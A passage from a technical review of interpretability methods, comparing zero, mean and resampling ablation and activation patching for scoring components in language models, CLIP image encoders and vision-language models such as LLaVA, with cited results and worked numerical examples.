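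Zero and mean ablation had nearly the same effect here, unlike with DINOv3's registers, where zeros did far more harm than means. This is probably because the mean of most attention coordinates is already close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. If so, a researcher can tell in advance when the choice between them is risky by checking how far a component's mean is from zero.

Two checks from 2026, both on language models only, also found that zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results for the components that matter most. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for mathematics. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 percentage points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by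 36.3. On plain arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Both methods lowered scores on general language benchmarks by about one point. The differences between the methods are within the variation across random seeds. Bair and colleagues also used zero ablation to find the heads, which would tend to favour that method slightly.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a broader comparison with five language models and six tasks. For each task, they selected the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples, then ablated that set and measured accuracy on every task. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for individual neurons, depending on the ranking method.

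Some neuron results changed with the replacement value. Li and Subramani also measured how much more accuracy the model lost when they ablated a selected set of neurons than when they ablated a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's original accuracy. For the neurons selected by one ranking method in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, this share fell from 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.36 with mean ablation. They used the same sets for both ablations, so the comparison does not show whether ranking neurons with mean ablation would have led to the same selection.

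These checks may differ from the GPT-2 test, in which zero ablation did far more spurious damage than mean ablation, because they ablated different components and used a different measure. The GPT-2 figures are medians over all components, most of which presumably matter little for the task. Ablating such a component deletes little information, so spoofing can make up most of its gap. The 2026 checks ablated top-ranked components, where deletion is probably the larger part of the gap, and measured accuracy, which does not reflect small changes in the output. If this explanation is right, the replacement value has its largest effect on the scores of unimportant components. It therefore matters more when testing whether a few heads are sufficient, which involves ablating all the unimportant components at once, than when testing whether those heads are necessary.

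### Scores for whole sets

Miller and colleagues found this sensitivity when they re-tested the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2. In the original test, these heads recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when the other heads were replaced by means. Resampled values gave a systematically lower score than means. Miller and colleagues drew the resampled values from sentences with three unrelated names, so their resampling is close to counterfactual replacement in the table above. The score also fell when they left the 26 heads intact at every token position, instead of only at the positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, and ablated the other heads at every position.

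Ablating connections between components instead of whole components raised the score substantially. The median score was well over 100% when the test ablated connections, replaced their values with means and used the specified positions. This setup most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the mechanism. These shifts are in addition to the effect of the reference set's size.

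The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each sentence first and then averaging gave a much higher score. Scores also varied widely between sentences under a single fixed method. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. The set can therefore average near 87% and still fail to reproduce the model at all on many sentences.

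Miller and colleagues show that there is no true set of components to find until the researcher chooses the ablation. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation erases these positions and breaks the model, so the connection belongs in the set. Resampling replaces them with identical positions from another input, so the output doesn't change and the connection is left out.

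An earlier study had scored three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against the set of components that zero ablation requires, and none fully recovered it. Scored against the set that resampling requires, all three were perfect. Mean ablation would match either zero ablation or resampling depending on how the researcher computes the mean, because a separate mean for each position preserves positional information, while a single mean over all positions removes it.

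Miller and colleagues also worked only with language models and small compiled transformers. The same choices could affect the result more in a generative VLM, because ablating everything outside a set replaces values at hundreds of visual tokens as well as at the text tokens.

### Is the mean too lenient?

Li and Janson argue that mean ablation does too much damage. Others object that it does too little, so sets of components pass a test they should fail. This criticism comes from causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. Under this method, a researcher who calls a component irrelevant must be able to replace its value with any value it takes on other inputs without harming the behaviour, which is a stronger requirement than replacing it with the mean alone.

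Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discuss the criticism because their own results depend on mean ablation. They trained small language models, with most weights fixed at zero, on Python code. They then looked for the smallest set of units that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, when every other unit was set to its mean. They report that the resampling requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and that their sets do not fully meet the causal scrubbing standard.

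Gao and colleagues nevertheless defend the mean against three objections from Chan and colleagues. The first is that it can put the model into unnatural states. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the set depends on units outside it, and that unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than help it. The second is that its effect on measured performance is unpredictable. They reply that this probably adds noise and lowers scores on average, so it is unlikely to make a set look better than it is. The third is that the mean removes variation the model may need. In response, they cite the opposite test, in which performance collapsed when they ablated the set itself and left everything else intact.

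The first two replies are reasonable for a sufficiency test, where extra damage only makes the test harder to pass. They do not apply to importance scores or necessity tests, where extra damage makes a component look more important than it is. They are also weaker when an algorithm chooses which units to keep. Gao and colleagues' algorithm does this by minimising the loss under mean ablation, so it could find the unusual cases in which an unnatural state lowers the loss.

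The third reply leaves a gap. In an invented example, a set of components adds 2 to the right answer's margin on every input. Another 100 components each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, but their noise always cancels out in the intact model. Replacing the 100 with their means leaves a margin of 2, so accuracy is 100%. Ablating the set instead leaves a margin of 0, so accuracy falls to chance. The set therefore passes both of Gao and colleagues' tests. But resampling each of the 100 from a different input stops their noise from cancelling. The noise then has a total standard deviation of 5, and accuracy is about 66%. The other components are therefore not irrelevant, even though the set can do the task alone if they stay fixed.

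Gao and colleagues also argue that mean ablation is stricter than a popular alternative, swapping values between two paired inputs. In one of their tasks, the model must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two programs in a pair use the same variable name, so the units that copy the name have the same values in both, and swapping those values changes nothing. In early experiments, swapping gave good scores much more easily but produced unsatisfying sets of units. The same problem could arise with images. If two pictures differ only in which side of the plate the cup is on, swapping values between them would not reveal the heads that recognise the cup, while using a mean over pictures of many different objects could.

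## Mean ablation inside CLIP's image encoder

CLIP's image encoder is the simplest part of a vision-language model to study with mean ablation, because the ViT version's output is a sum of its components' contributions. Mean-ablation experiments suggest that a small part of the encoder accounts for nearly all of its performance, but the extent to which this holds depends on which paths through the encoder the experiment blocks.

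### The image vector as a sum

Applying CLIP's final linear projection, $P$, to each term of the class token's residual stream gives

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,r^{(0)}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,a^{(l)}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,m^{(l)}_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term comes from the learned class token and is the same for every image. Each attention block and each MLP block then contributes one term.

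In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues split the attention terms further. Each head takes a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its output at the class token divides by position as well as by head:

$$P\,a^{(l)}_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,r_i^{(l-1)}$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to position $i$, and $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The vector $c_{i,l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$ to the output from position $i$. ViT-L-14, a common size, has 24 layers of 16 heads and splits an image into 256 patches. Including the class token, there are 98,688 attention terms, plus 24 MLP terms and the constant. Summing the attention terms over positions gives one vector per head, and summing them over layers and heads gives one per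 position.

To average out a component $A$, the researcher subtracts its term and adds the term's mean over the reference set:

$$M^{\setminus A}(I)=M_{\text{image}}(I)-c_A(I)+\bar c_A$$

This happens after all the layers have run, so it measures only the direct effect.

Many versions of CLIP also have a layer normalisation before the projection. It subtracts the mean of the state's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the whole sum. Gandelsman and colleagues take these two numbers from the intact run on each image, fold the division into $P$ and spread the leftover constant evenly over the attention terms. This makes the split exact for the intact model. Ablating a component would change both numbers slightly, which the method ignores. The error is probably small for classification, because a different standard deviation mostly rescales the image vector,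 and that does not change which class has the highest cosine similarity.

### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They mean-ablated the direct effects of all the MLP blocks at once. In a separate test, they mean-ablated the class-token terms ($i=0$), which the attention heads pass from the class token's position back to itself.

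| ImageNet accuracy | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 70.22% | 75.25% | 77.95% |
| All MLP terms averaged | 67.04% | 74.12% | 76.30% |
| All class-token terms averaged | 69.37% | 74.38% | 76.89% |
| Both averaged | 67.32% | 73.87% | 76.29% |

Losing every MLP term costs between 1.1 and 3.2 points, and losing the class-token terms as well costs at most another quarter of a point. Nearly all the information that reaches the output directly therefore comes from heads reading image patches. (In ViT-B-16, averaging both groups does slightly less harm than averaging the MLP terms alone. Accuracy losses do not simply add up.)

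They then mean-ablated the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply.

Gandelsman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the last four attention layers of ViT-L-14 preserve on their own. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan searches about 3,500 short image descriptions for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output. It removes that direction and repeats. They reduced each of the 64 heads in those layers to 60 such directions and mean-ablated all the MLPs and all the earlier attention layers. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. If every term were mean-ablated, all images would have the same vector and accuracy would be 0.1%, so the sufficiency score is about 0.97. This score includes any accuracy lost by reducing the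 heads to text directions. The 64 heads are a sixth of the model's 384.

Late heads also stand out in at least one experiment where later layers process the altered output. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed one head at a time in the encoder of a Chinese-language CLIP with 144 heads. They cut the head's attention to image patches to a tenth and rescaled, which is not mean ablation. Suppressing some heads improved the matching of captions to images, and the five heads whose suppression helped most were all in the last three layers. The best result raised average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. So a head can strongly influence the output in a way that hurts performance on a given task.

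Because each head has its own term, researchers can also look for the heads that carry a particular kind of information. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a way to determine a head's role from its weights without any images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads that process text in pictures.

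In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used mean ablation to look for gender bias in ViT-L-14. The model chose among 42 occupations for each of 25,416 photographs of people. Mean-ablating four late heads lowered Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly the predicted occupation depends on gender, from 0.381 to 0.362, and raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. But the four heads account for only about 5% of the measured association, and the effect of ablation on age bias was weaker and less consistent.

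### What a small direct effect leaves out

Other researchers have taken the MLP result as a reason to exclude MLPs. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), for instance, omits them partly because of their "limited direct impact". The table above supports that description, but concluding that the MLPs do little would be a mistake.

In ViT-L-14, each MLP block runs separately at 257 positions, but only its output at the class token can affect the image vector directly. The other 256 outputs have no direct effect, so replacing the MLPs' direct effects with their means leaves almost everything the MLPs do in place.

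An MLP's output at a patch can still affect the encoder's output if a later head reads it. Suppose an MLP in layer 12 detects fur in one patch and a head in layer 22 copies that information to the class token. In the sum, the fur information is part of the head's term. Mean-ablating the MLP's direct effect leaves that information intact, while mean-ablating the head's direct effect removes it, so the experiment attributes it entirely to the head. The table would be the same if the encoder's MLPs did all the recognition and its late heads only collected the results.

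The early attention layers also mostly prepare the patches for later layers, and a direct-effect measurement does not capture that contribution. The sufficiency score of 0.97 has the same limitation, because the 64 late heads got their inputs from a fully working encoder. Given those inputs, the heads are enough to assemble the image vector.

### Neurons acting through later heads

To measure what the MLPs contribute through later heads, start from the head's term, $c_{i,l',h}$. The vector the head reads at position $i$ is itself a sum:

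$$r_i^{(l'-1)}=r_i^{(0)}+\sum_{l<l'}\big(a_i^{(l)}+m_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Each MLP output splits into neurons. Neuron $n$ of layer $l$ adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ at position $i$, which is its activation times a fixed vector. Put this into the head's term and keep only the part due to that neuron. Adding up over positions, heads and later layers gives what Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) call the neuron's second-order effect:

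$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i\underbrace{p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)}_{\text{depends on the image}}\;\underbrace{P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The first factor is a number that depends on how active the neuron is at a position and how much the head attends there. The second is the vector that the neuron produces at the output through this head. Like a direct effect, $\phi$ is an additive part of the image vector, so a researcher can replace it with its mean in the same way.

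The formula covers only paths that go from the neuron through one later head to the output. It leaves out paths through later MLPs or through two or more heads in sequence. It also holds the attention weights fixed, although a neuron can change them by altering the queries and keys. The indirect effect includes all these paths because measuring it involves replacing the activation and recomputing everything after it.

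Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two in OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. They averaged out every neuron in layer 9 at once.

| Effect averaged out in layer 9 | ImageNet accuracy | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

The original CLIP paper reports about 63% accuracy for the intact model, so blocking the second-order paths lowers accuracy by roughly 34 points. That is about three times the drop from ablating the neurons outright, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that MLPs are unimportant.

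The second-order paths are only some of the paths that the full ablation affects, so ablating them alone can do more damage only if the other paths partly compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirms in language models but finds incomplete. Later layers adjust and restore some of the lost information when the encoder runs with layer 9's neurons ablated, but they cannot do so when the researcher edits the sum afterwards.

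This could happen in two ways, and the accuracy figures cannot distinguish between them. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the correct answer's margin through later heads.

| | Backup | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| What another component does | adds 2 if the neuron is ablated | subtracts 2 while the neuron is active |
| Net contribution in the intact model | 3 | 1 |
| Loss when the second-order effect is averaged out | 3 | 3 |
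| Loss when the neuron is ablated and the rest recomputed | 1 | 1 |

With a backup, the neuron supplies 3 in normal operation, and the full ablation understates its role. With cancellation, its net contribution was only 1, and the second-order figure overstates it. Both can happen in the same network, with different implications for sparsity. Backups mean that more components can do the job than the model normally uses, while cancellation means that some large terms in the sum matter less than their size suggests.

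The 52.3% accuracy means that the encoder still works fairly well without the image-specific output of this MLP layer, so it is the relevant figure for deciding which parts to delete. The 29.6% accuracy means that much of the useful content of the image vector normally passes through the layer's neurons and then through a head. Explaining how the intact model reaches its answer requires something closer to this second figure.

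In ViT-B-32, the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10, and the largest direct effects of attention are in layers 9 to 11 (counting from 0). This is consistent with late MLPs extracting information about what is in the patches and the heads just after them collecting it. In ViT-L-14, the largest drop from ablating any one layer is smaller and the effect is spread over more layers, so the larger model seems to depend less on any single MLP layer.

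### Few images or few neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues report that each neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images. They kept each neuron's effect on the images where it was largest and replaced it with the mean on all the others. Accuracy barely changed, even though they did this to all the neurons in a layer at once. Accuracy dropped considerably when they instead replaced each neuron's effect with the mean only on its 100 strongest images.

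This is sparsity over inputs, which is easy to confuse with sparsity over components, where a few neurons are enough for all images. For example, a model might rely on a different single neuron in a 100-neuron layer for each of 100 test images. The layer is then as sparse as possible over inputs, because each neuron matters for only 1% of the images. But it is not sparse at all over components, because a model that keeps only ten of the neurons will get only ten images right.

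CLIP's neurons are less extreme than this, since each responds to several kinds of image and many overlap. Still, the 2% figure is no reason to expect that a small fixed set of neurons could handle ImageNet. A narrower test set would change this. If all the images showed boats, most neurons might never be strongly active, and a researcher could safely replace their activations with the mean.

In one demonstration, Gandelsman and colleagues found between 29 and 59 active neurons per image in layer 9, under 2% of the layer's 3,072 neurons. They counted a neuron as active when its effect was above the 98th percentile of its own effects across ImageNet. By that definition, each neuron is active on 2% of ImageNet images, so the average image has 2% of the neurons active, or about 61. A count near 2% therefore follows from the threshold and is not separate evidence of sparsity.

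Sparsity over inputs also limits what single-neuron ablation can detect. If a neuron matters on 2% of the test images, ablating it can lower overall accuracy by at most about two points, and only if the model then fails on all of those images. Because other neurons cover the same concepts, the actual drop will usually be far smaller and may be hard to distinguish from noise. Gandelsman and colleagues mention this redundancy as a reason why ablating one neuron at a time reveals little. Measuring the drop only on images where the neuron is strongly active would give a clearer signal.

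Each neuron's second-order effect can also be approximated using a single direction. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each effect with its mean plus a varying amount of one fixed direction, and accuracy hardly fell. In principle, the effect could point almost anywhere depending on the image, because a neuron reaches the output through many heads and each head turns the neuron's fixed vector in a different direction. In layer 9, the best single direction captures only about half of the variance, so the other half seems to matter little for classification.

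### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP's ResNet models

CLIP models built on a ResNet also add each block's output to what came before, but they then apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Their output therefore can't be written as a sum over layers, and only the final step is linear enough to decompose.

In that step, the last convolutional block produces a grid of positions with one activation per neuron at each. The model appends the average over all positions as a class token, and a single attention layer combines everything into the image vector. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split this vector into one contribution for every combination of a neuron $n$ and a head $h$:

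$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

The activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$ is $z_{i,n}$, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of head $h$'s matrix for neuron $n$. A neuron-head pair is a path from one neuron through one head to the output. It is the ResNet counterpart of a single piece of the second-order effect.

Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contribution with its mean plus a multiple of one direction, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. For whole neurons, summed over heads, accuracy was 66.9% with one direction and 70.0% with four. The result for pairs follows from the formula, because the bracket is a number multiplying a fixed row. The result for neurons is a finding about the trained model, in which different heads send the same neuron's signal in noticeably different directions.

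Their sparsity test used RN50x16. They ranked the pairs by the average length of their contribution vectors over each pair's strongest images out of 1,000. They kept the same top-ranked pairs for every image and mean-ablated the rest. Keeping 20% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping 10% gave accuracy nearly 38 percentage points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Mean-ablating the neurons' activations, which can also change the attention weights, gave even lower accuracy than mean-ablating their contributions. The pattern was the same in a larger model, RN50x64.

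This is sparsity over components, unlike the 2% figure, because the same pairs stay in place for every image. The degree of sparsity depends on the total number of pairs, and RN50x16 has 3,072 neurons in its last block and 48 heads in its attention layer.

| Unit | Total | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3,072 | 307 | 614 |
| Neuron-head pairs | 147,456 | about 14,700 | about 29,500 |

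Although 29,500 paths are a small percentage of the total, they make a very large explanation, with too many paths for anyone to inspect one by one. The set has almost ten times as many paths as the block has neurons, and it could include every neuron. Even the top 10% of pairs would average nearly five per neuron, so the model could be sparse in pairs while needing all its neurons and heads.

Keeping 307 neurons with all 48 of their heads keeps about 14,700 pairs, as many as keeping the top 10% of pairs. The neuron ranking must keep or drop all of a neuron's pairs together, while the pair ranking can select them individually. Every set of neurons is also a set of pairs, so the best set of pairs can never do worse than the best set of neurons containing the same number of pairs. But the 38-point gap is large enough to suggest that a typical neuron matters through a few heads and contributes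 little through the others.

The ranking could be improved in either unit. It uses the length of a contribution, which does not measure whether the contribution favours the right class. A long vector that is nearly the same for every image would also rank high, although replacing it with its mean changes little. Ranking by the right answer's score might therefore keep the same accuracy with fewer pairs.

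Bu and Gandelsman's work on segmentation, the task of labeling each region of an image, suggests that individual concepts are also spread widely. For each class, they combined the activation maps of the pairs whose directions were most similar to the class name. Overlap with the correct regions rose from 20.0% with 100 pairs per class to 26.2% with 20,000, about 14% of all pairs. They had expected a small number of pairs to work best.

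### Other image encoders

Not all vision transformers concentrate their direct effects in a few late layers. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the decomposition so that it works for other designs. Their program traces the computation backwards from the output and splits it wherever the operations are linear. They applied it to CLIP and five image encoders without a text encoder, then replaced the layers' direct contributions with their means, starting from the last layer and working back.

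ImageNet accuracy fell quickly to zero for CLIP and for DINOv2, which was trained on a large image collection without captions. For the four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of their layers were ablated. Ablating the last four layers of MaxViT barely changed its accuracy.

Gandelsman and colleagues had worked in the opposite order, from the first layer forwards, which tests whether the late layers are sufficient, while working backwards tests whether they are necessary. Judged by direct effects, CLIP's late attention layers are both. In the ImageNet models the late layers are not necessary, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that these models encode useful features redundantly across layers. DINO was trained on ImageNet without labels and behaved like the models trained with them, so the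 labels probably don't explain the difference from CLIP. It is hard to say more about the cause from only six models, which also differ in architecture and amount of data.

They also found that single components of Swin and MaxViT do not respond strongly to any one image feature, such as colour or location, although groups of components encode these features well. Searching for a few important heads would probably work less well in these models than in CLIP.

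These results all concern direct contributions, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave paths through several components to future work. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) include such paths. They treat the heads and MLP blocks of a vision transformer as points in a network and look for a small set of connections that is enough to recognise one class, such as zebras. They replace the value on every other connection with its value on a copy of the image in which software has removed the animal and filled in the gap. This method can identify an MLP as part of the mechanism even if it affects the result only through a later head, whereas a direct-effect measurement would miss it.

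They applied this method to an ImageNet classifier and to OpenCLIP's ViT-B-32, and report sets of connections up to ten times sparser than those from earlier automatic methods. Because the method uses counterfactual replacement, it can leave out connections that carry only the background, such as the grassland behind a zebra, even if the model uses them.

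## Scoring attention heads one at a time

The simplest importance score for an attention head is the average drop in performance when a researcher ablates that head and leaves all the others intact. In HONES, Wang, Hu and Jiang write it as

$$S(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{P}(x,y)-\mathcal{P}^{\setminus h}(x,y)\big]$$

where $x$ is an image with its question, $y$ is the right answer, $\mathcal{P}$ is any metric on which higher is better, and $\mathcal{P}^{\setminus h}$ is the same metric with head $h$ ablated. A negative score means that the model does better without the head.

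Suppose a model answers four questions with these logit differences:

| Logit difference | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Head ablated | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |

The head's score is 0.5, a fifth of the average margin. The score would be zero if the metric were accuracy, because the model still gets all four questions right. Three quarters of the drop in margin comes from the third question, so the head may matter only for certain images.

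Scoring every head takes one forward pass per head and input, plus one pass per input with no ablation. Scoring LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads on the 12,647 questions in the V-SEAM study would take about 13 million passes. Saving the states of the layers before the ablated head cuts the computation roughly in half, because ablation changes only what comes after. Captions take more computation because the model runs once for every token it writes.

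### Activation patching

Activation patching starts from a model that is giving a different answer and tests whether one head's output can bring the original answer back. Stöhr and colleagues used pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places, with the same question for both. For each head, they followed three steps:

1. Run the model on the first picture (the clean run) and save the head's output at every token position.
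2. Run it on the second picture (the corrupted run), where the opposite answer is correct.
3. Repeat the corrupted run with the saved output in place of the head's own.

In all three runs they measured the logit difference in the same direction, as the clean run's answer minus the corrupted run's answer. The recovery score is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patch}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corr}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corr}}}$$

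Suppose the cup is on the left in the clean picture and the logit difference is 4. In the corrupted picture it is −3, and patching one head raises it to −1.25. The recovery is $(-1.25+3)/(4+3)=0.25$. Patching the head moves the logit difference a quarter of the way back to its clean value, but the model still answers "right". If the model is equally confident in both runs, a head needs a recovery above 0.5 to change the answer.

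Averaged over datasets, the highest recovery for any decoder head was 1.0 in Gemma3-4B, 0.32 in Ministral3-3B and 0.26 in InternVL3.5-4B. One head in Gemma can therefore restore the whole answer, but probably no single head can in the other two models. Some heads had negative scores, as low as −0.28 in Gemma, meaning that patching them pushed the model further towards the wrong answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect such heads. Probability is less suitable because the clean answer's probability is often already close to zero in the corrupted run and can't fall much further.

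Stöhr and colleagues used only pairs for which the model answered both pictures correctly, because otherwise there is no correct behaviour to restore. Their scores therefore show which heads contribute to correct answers, and different heads could be responsible for the models' mistakes.

Mean ablation and patching can give conflicting results for the same head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why, using an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third.

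| The third component needs | Ablating A in a working run | Patching A into a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | breaks the behaviour | changes nothing |
| either A or B | changes nothing | restores the behaviour |

Ablation tests whether the model needs the head when everything else works, while patching tests whether the head's saved output from the clean picture is enough when the model is otherwise run on the wrong one. Patching also favours late heads. Their saved output already includes what earlier layers computed from the clean picture, so a late head that only passes the answer along can be credited with the whole computation.

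Single-head scores may reveal little about an image encoder. No encoder head in Ministral or InternVL had a recovery above 0.025, yet patching the encoder's entire output into the decoder gave 0.98 to 1.0. The high recovery follows from the design, because the question is the same in both runs and patching the encoder's output makes the decoder's whole input match the clean run. The low scores show only that no encoder head is enough by itself. Stöhr and colleagues suggest that the encoder spreads spatial information across many image tokens. In that case, patching one of several hundred heads would leave nearly all of the encoder's output representing the wrong picture.

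### V-SEAM's positive and negative heads

V-SEAM, by Wang, Hu and Jiang, uses patching for layers and ablation for heads. It studies LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. Its yes-or-no questions come from GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Some ask whether an object is present, and others ask about an attribute such as colour or a relation such as who is holding what.

The patching used pairs of pictures meant to differ in only one respect. GPT-4o rewrote each question with one change, for example from a blue shirt to a black one. One program then outlined the relevant part of the picture, and another repainted it. The researchers checked the results by hand and discarded about 10% of the edits. On colour questions, CLIP's image vectors before and after editing had a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.69 when a diffusion model redrew the whole picture.

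Patching whole layers suggested that the models match objects to words mainly in layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. At the last token of the prompt, the most influential attention layer came before the most influential MLP layer (16 and 18 in LLaVA, 13 and 23 in InstructBLIP). Wang, Hu and Jiang conclude that attention retrieves the evidence and the MLPs do more to determine the answer.

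Patching every head at every token would have taken a lot of compute, so they scored heads on the unedited pictures, replacing each head with the mean of its sibling heads. Positive heads are those whose replacement most lowers the right answer's probability on questions the model gets right. Negative heads are those whose replacement most raises it on questions the model gets wrong. They then removed the top ten heads of each kind. In another test, they instead scaled the positive heads up and the negative ones down. The table averages their accuracies over the question types at each level.

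| Accuracy (%) | LLaVA: object | attribute | relation | InstructBLIP: object | attribute | relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.2 | 77.5 | 83.0 | 91.1 | 79.5 | 89.3 |
| Ten random heads removed | 89.9 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Ten positive heads removed | 88.1 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| Ten negative heads removed | 92.8 | 81.8 | 89.1 | 94.4 | 82.8 | 95.4 |
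| Both sets rescaled | 93.2 | 82.8 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 84.1 | 96.4 |

The scores clearly identify heads that matter more than random ones. But without the ten heads with the most positive scores, LLaVA still keeps at least 90% of its advantage over guessing, which gets about 50% on these questions. The only large loss is InstructBLIP's on relation questions.

The gains from removing negative heads may be partly due to overfitting, since Wang, Hu and Jiang chose the heads and measured the gains on the same questions. When they chose LLaVA's heads and scaling factors using a random 10% of the questions and tested on all of them, rescaling raised average accuracy by 2.7 points instead of 5.5. When they used 20% of the questions, the gain was 4.9 points.

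The same head can be both "positive" and "negative". Four of InstructBLIP's ten positive heads for colour questions are also among its ten negative ones, although Wang, Hu and Jiang describe the two groups as mutually exclusive. A head could qualify for both lists by making the model more confident in whichever answer it is already giving. Replacing such a head would lower the right answer's probability when the model is right and raise it when the model is wrong. This effect cannot explain everything, since removing the negative heads raised accuracy. In LLaVA, no head is on both lists for the same kind of question.

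Head number 11 appears unusually often on LLaVA's negative lists. For all seven kinds of question, the list includes head 11 from each of the last three layers. Of the 37 different heads on these lists, eight are number 11 in their layer, when chance would give about one. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so a head's number should be unrelated to its role. The pattern could come from how the code separates the heads' outputs, in which case some of these "heads" may not be attention heads at all. The accuracy changes would still be real, but it would be unclear which parts of the model caused them.

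### Self-repair and redundancy

An ablation score can also be too low because other components make up for the missing head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual statements. They ablated one layer at a time, using values from other prompts, and compared the resulting loss with the layer's direct effect on the answer. They expected the loss to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

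Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers that normally push the answer's logit down also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest for ablations at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier work had suggested that models learn to compensate this way from dropout, but this model was trained without it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads, on ordinary text. They define

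$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

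Some self-repair needs no backup component. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by its size, so if ablating a head shrinks the stream, everything left in it counts for more. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. Mean ablation does not avoid the problem. When they replaced one head's output with its mean in a small model, the stream shrank on 99% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Some self-repair also comes from cancellation. If later neurons subtract something in response to a head, ablating the head removes that subtraction too. This may happen with CLIP's neurons.

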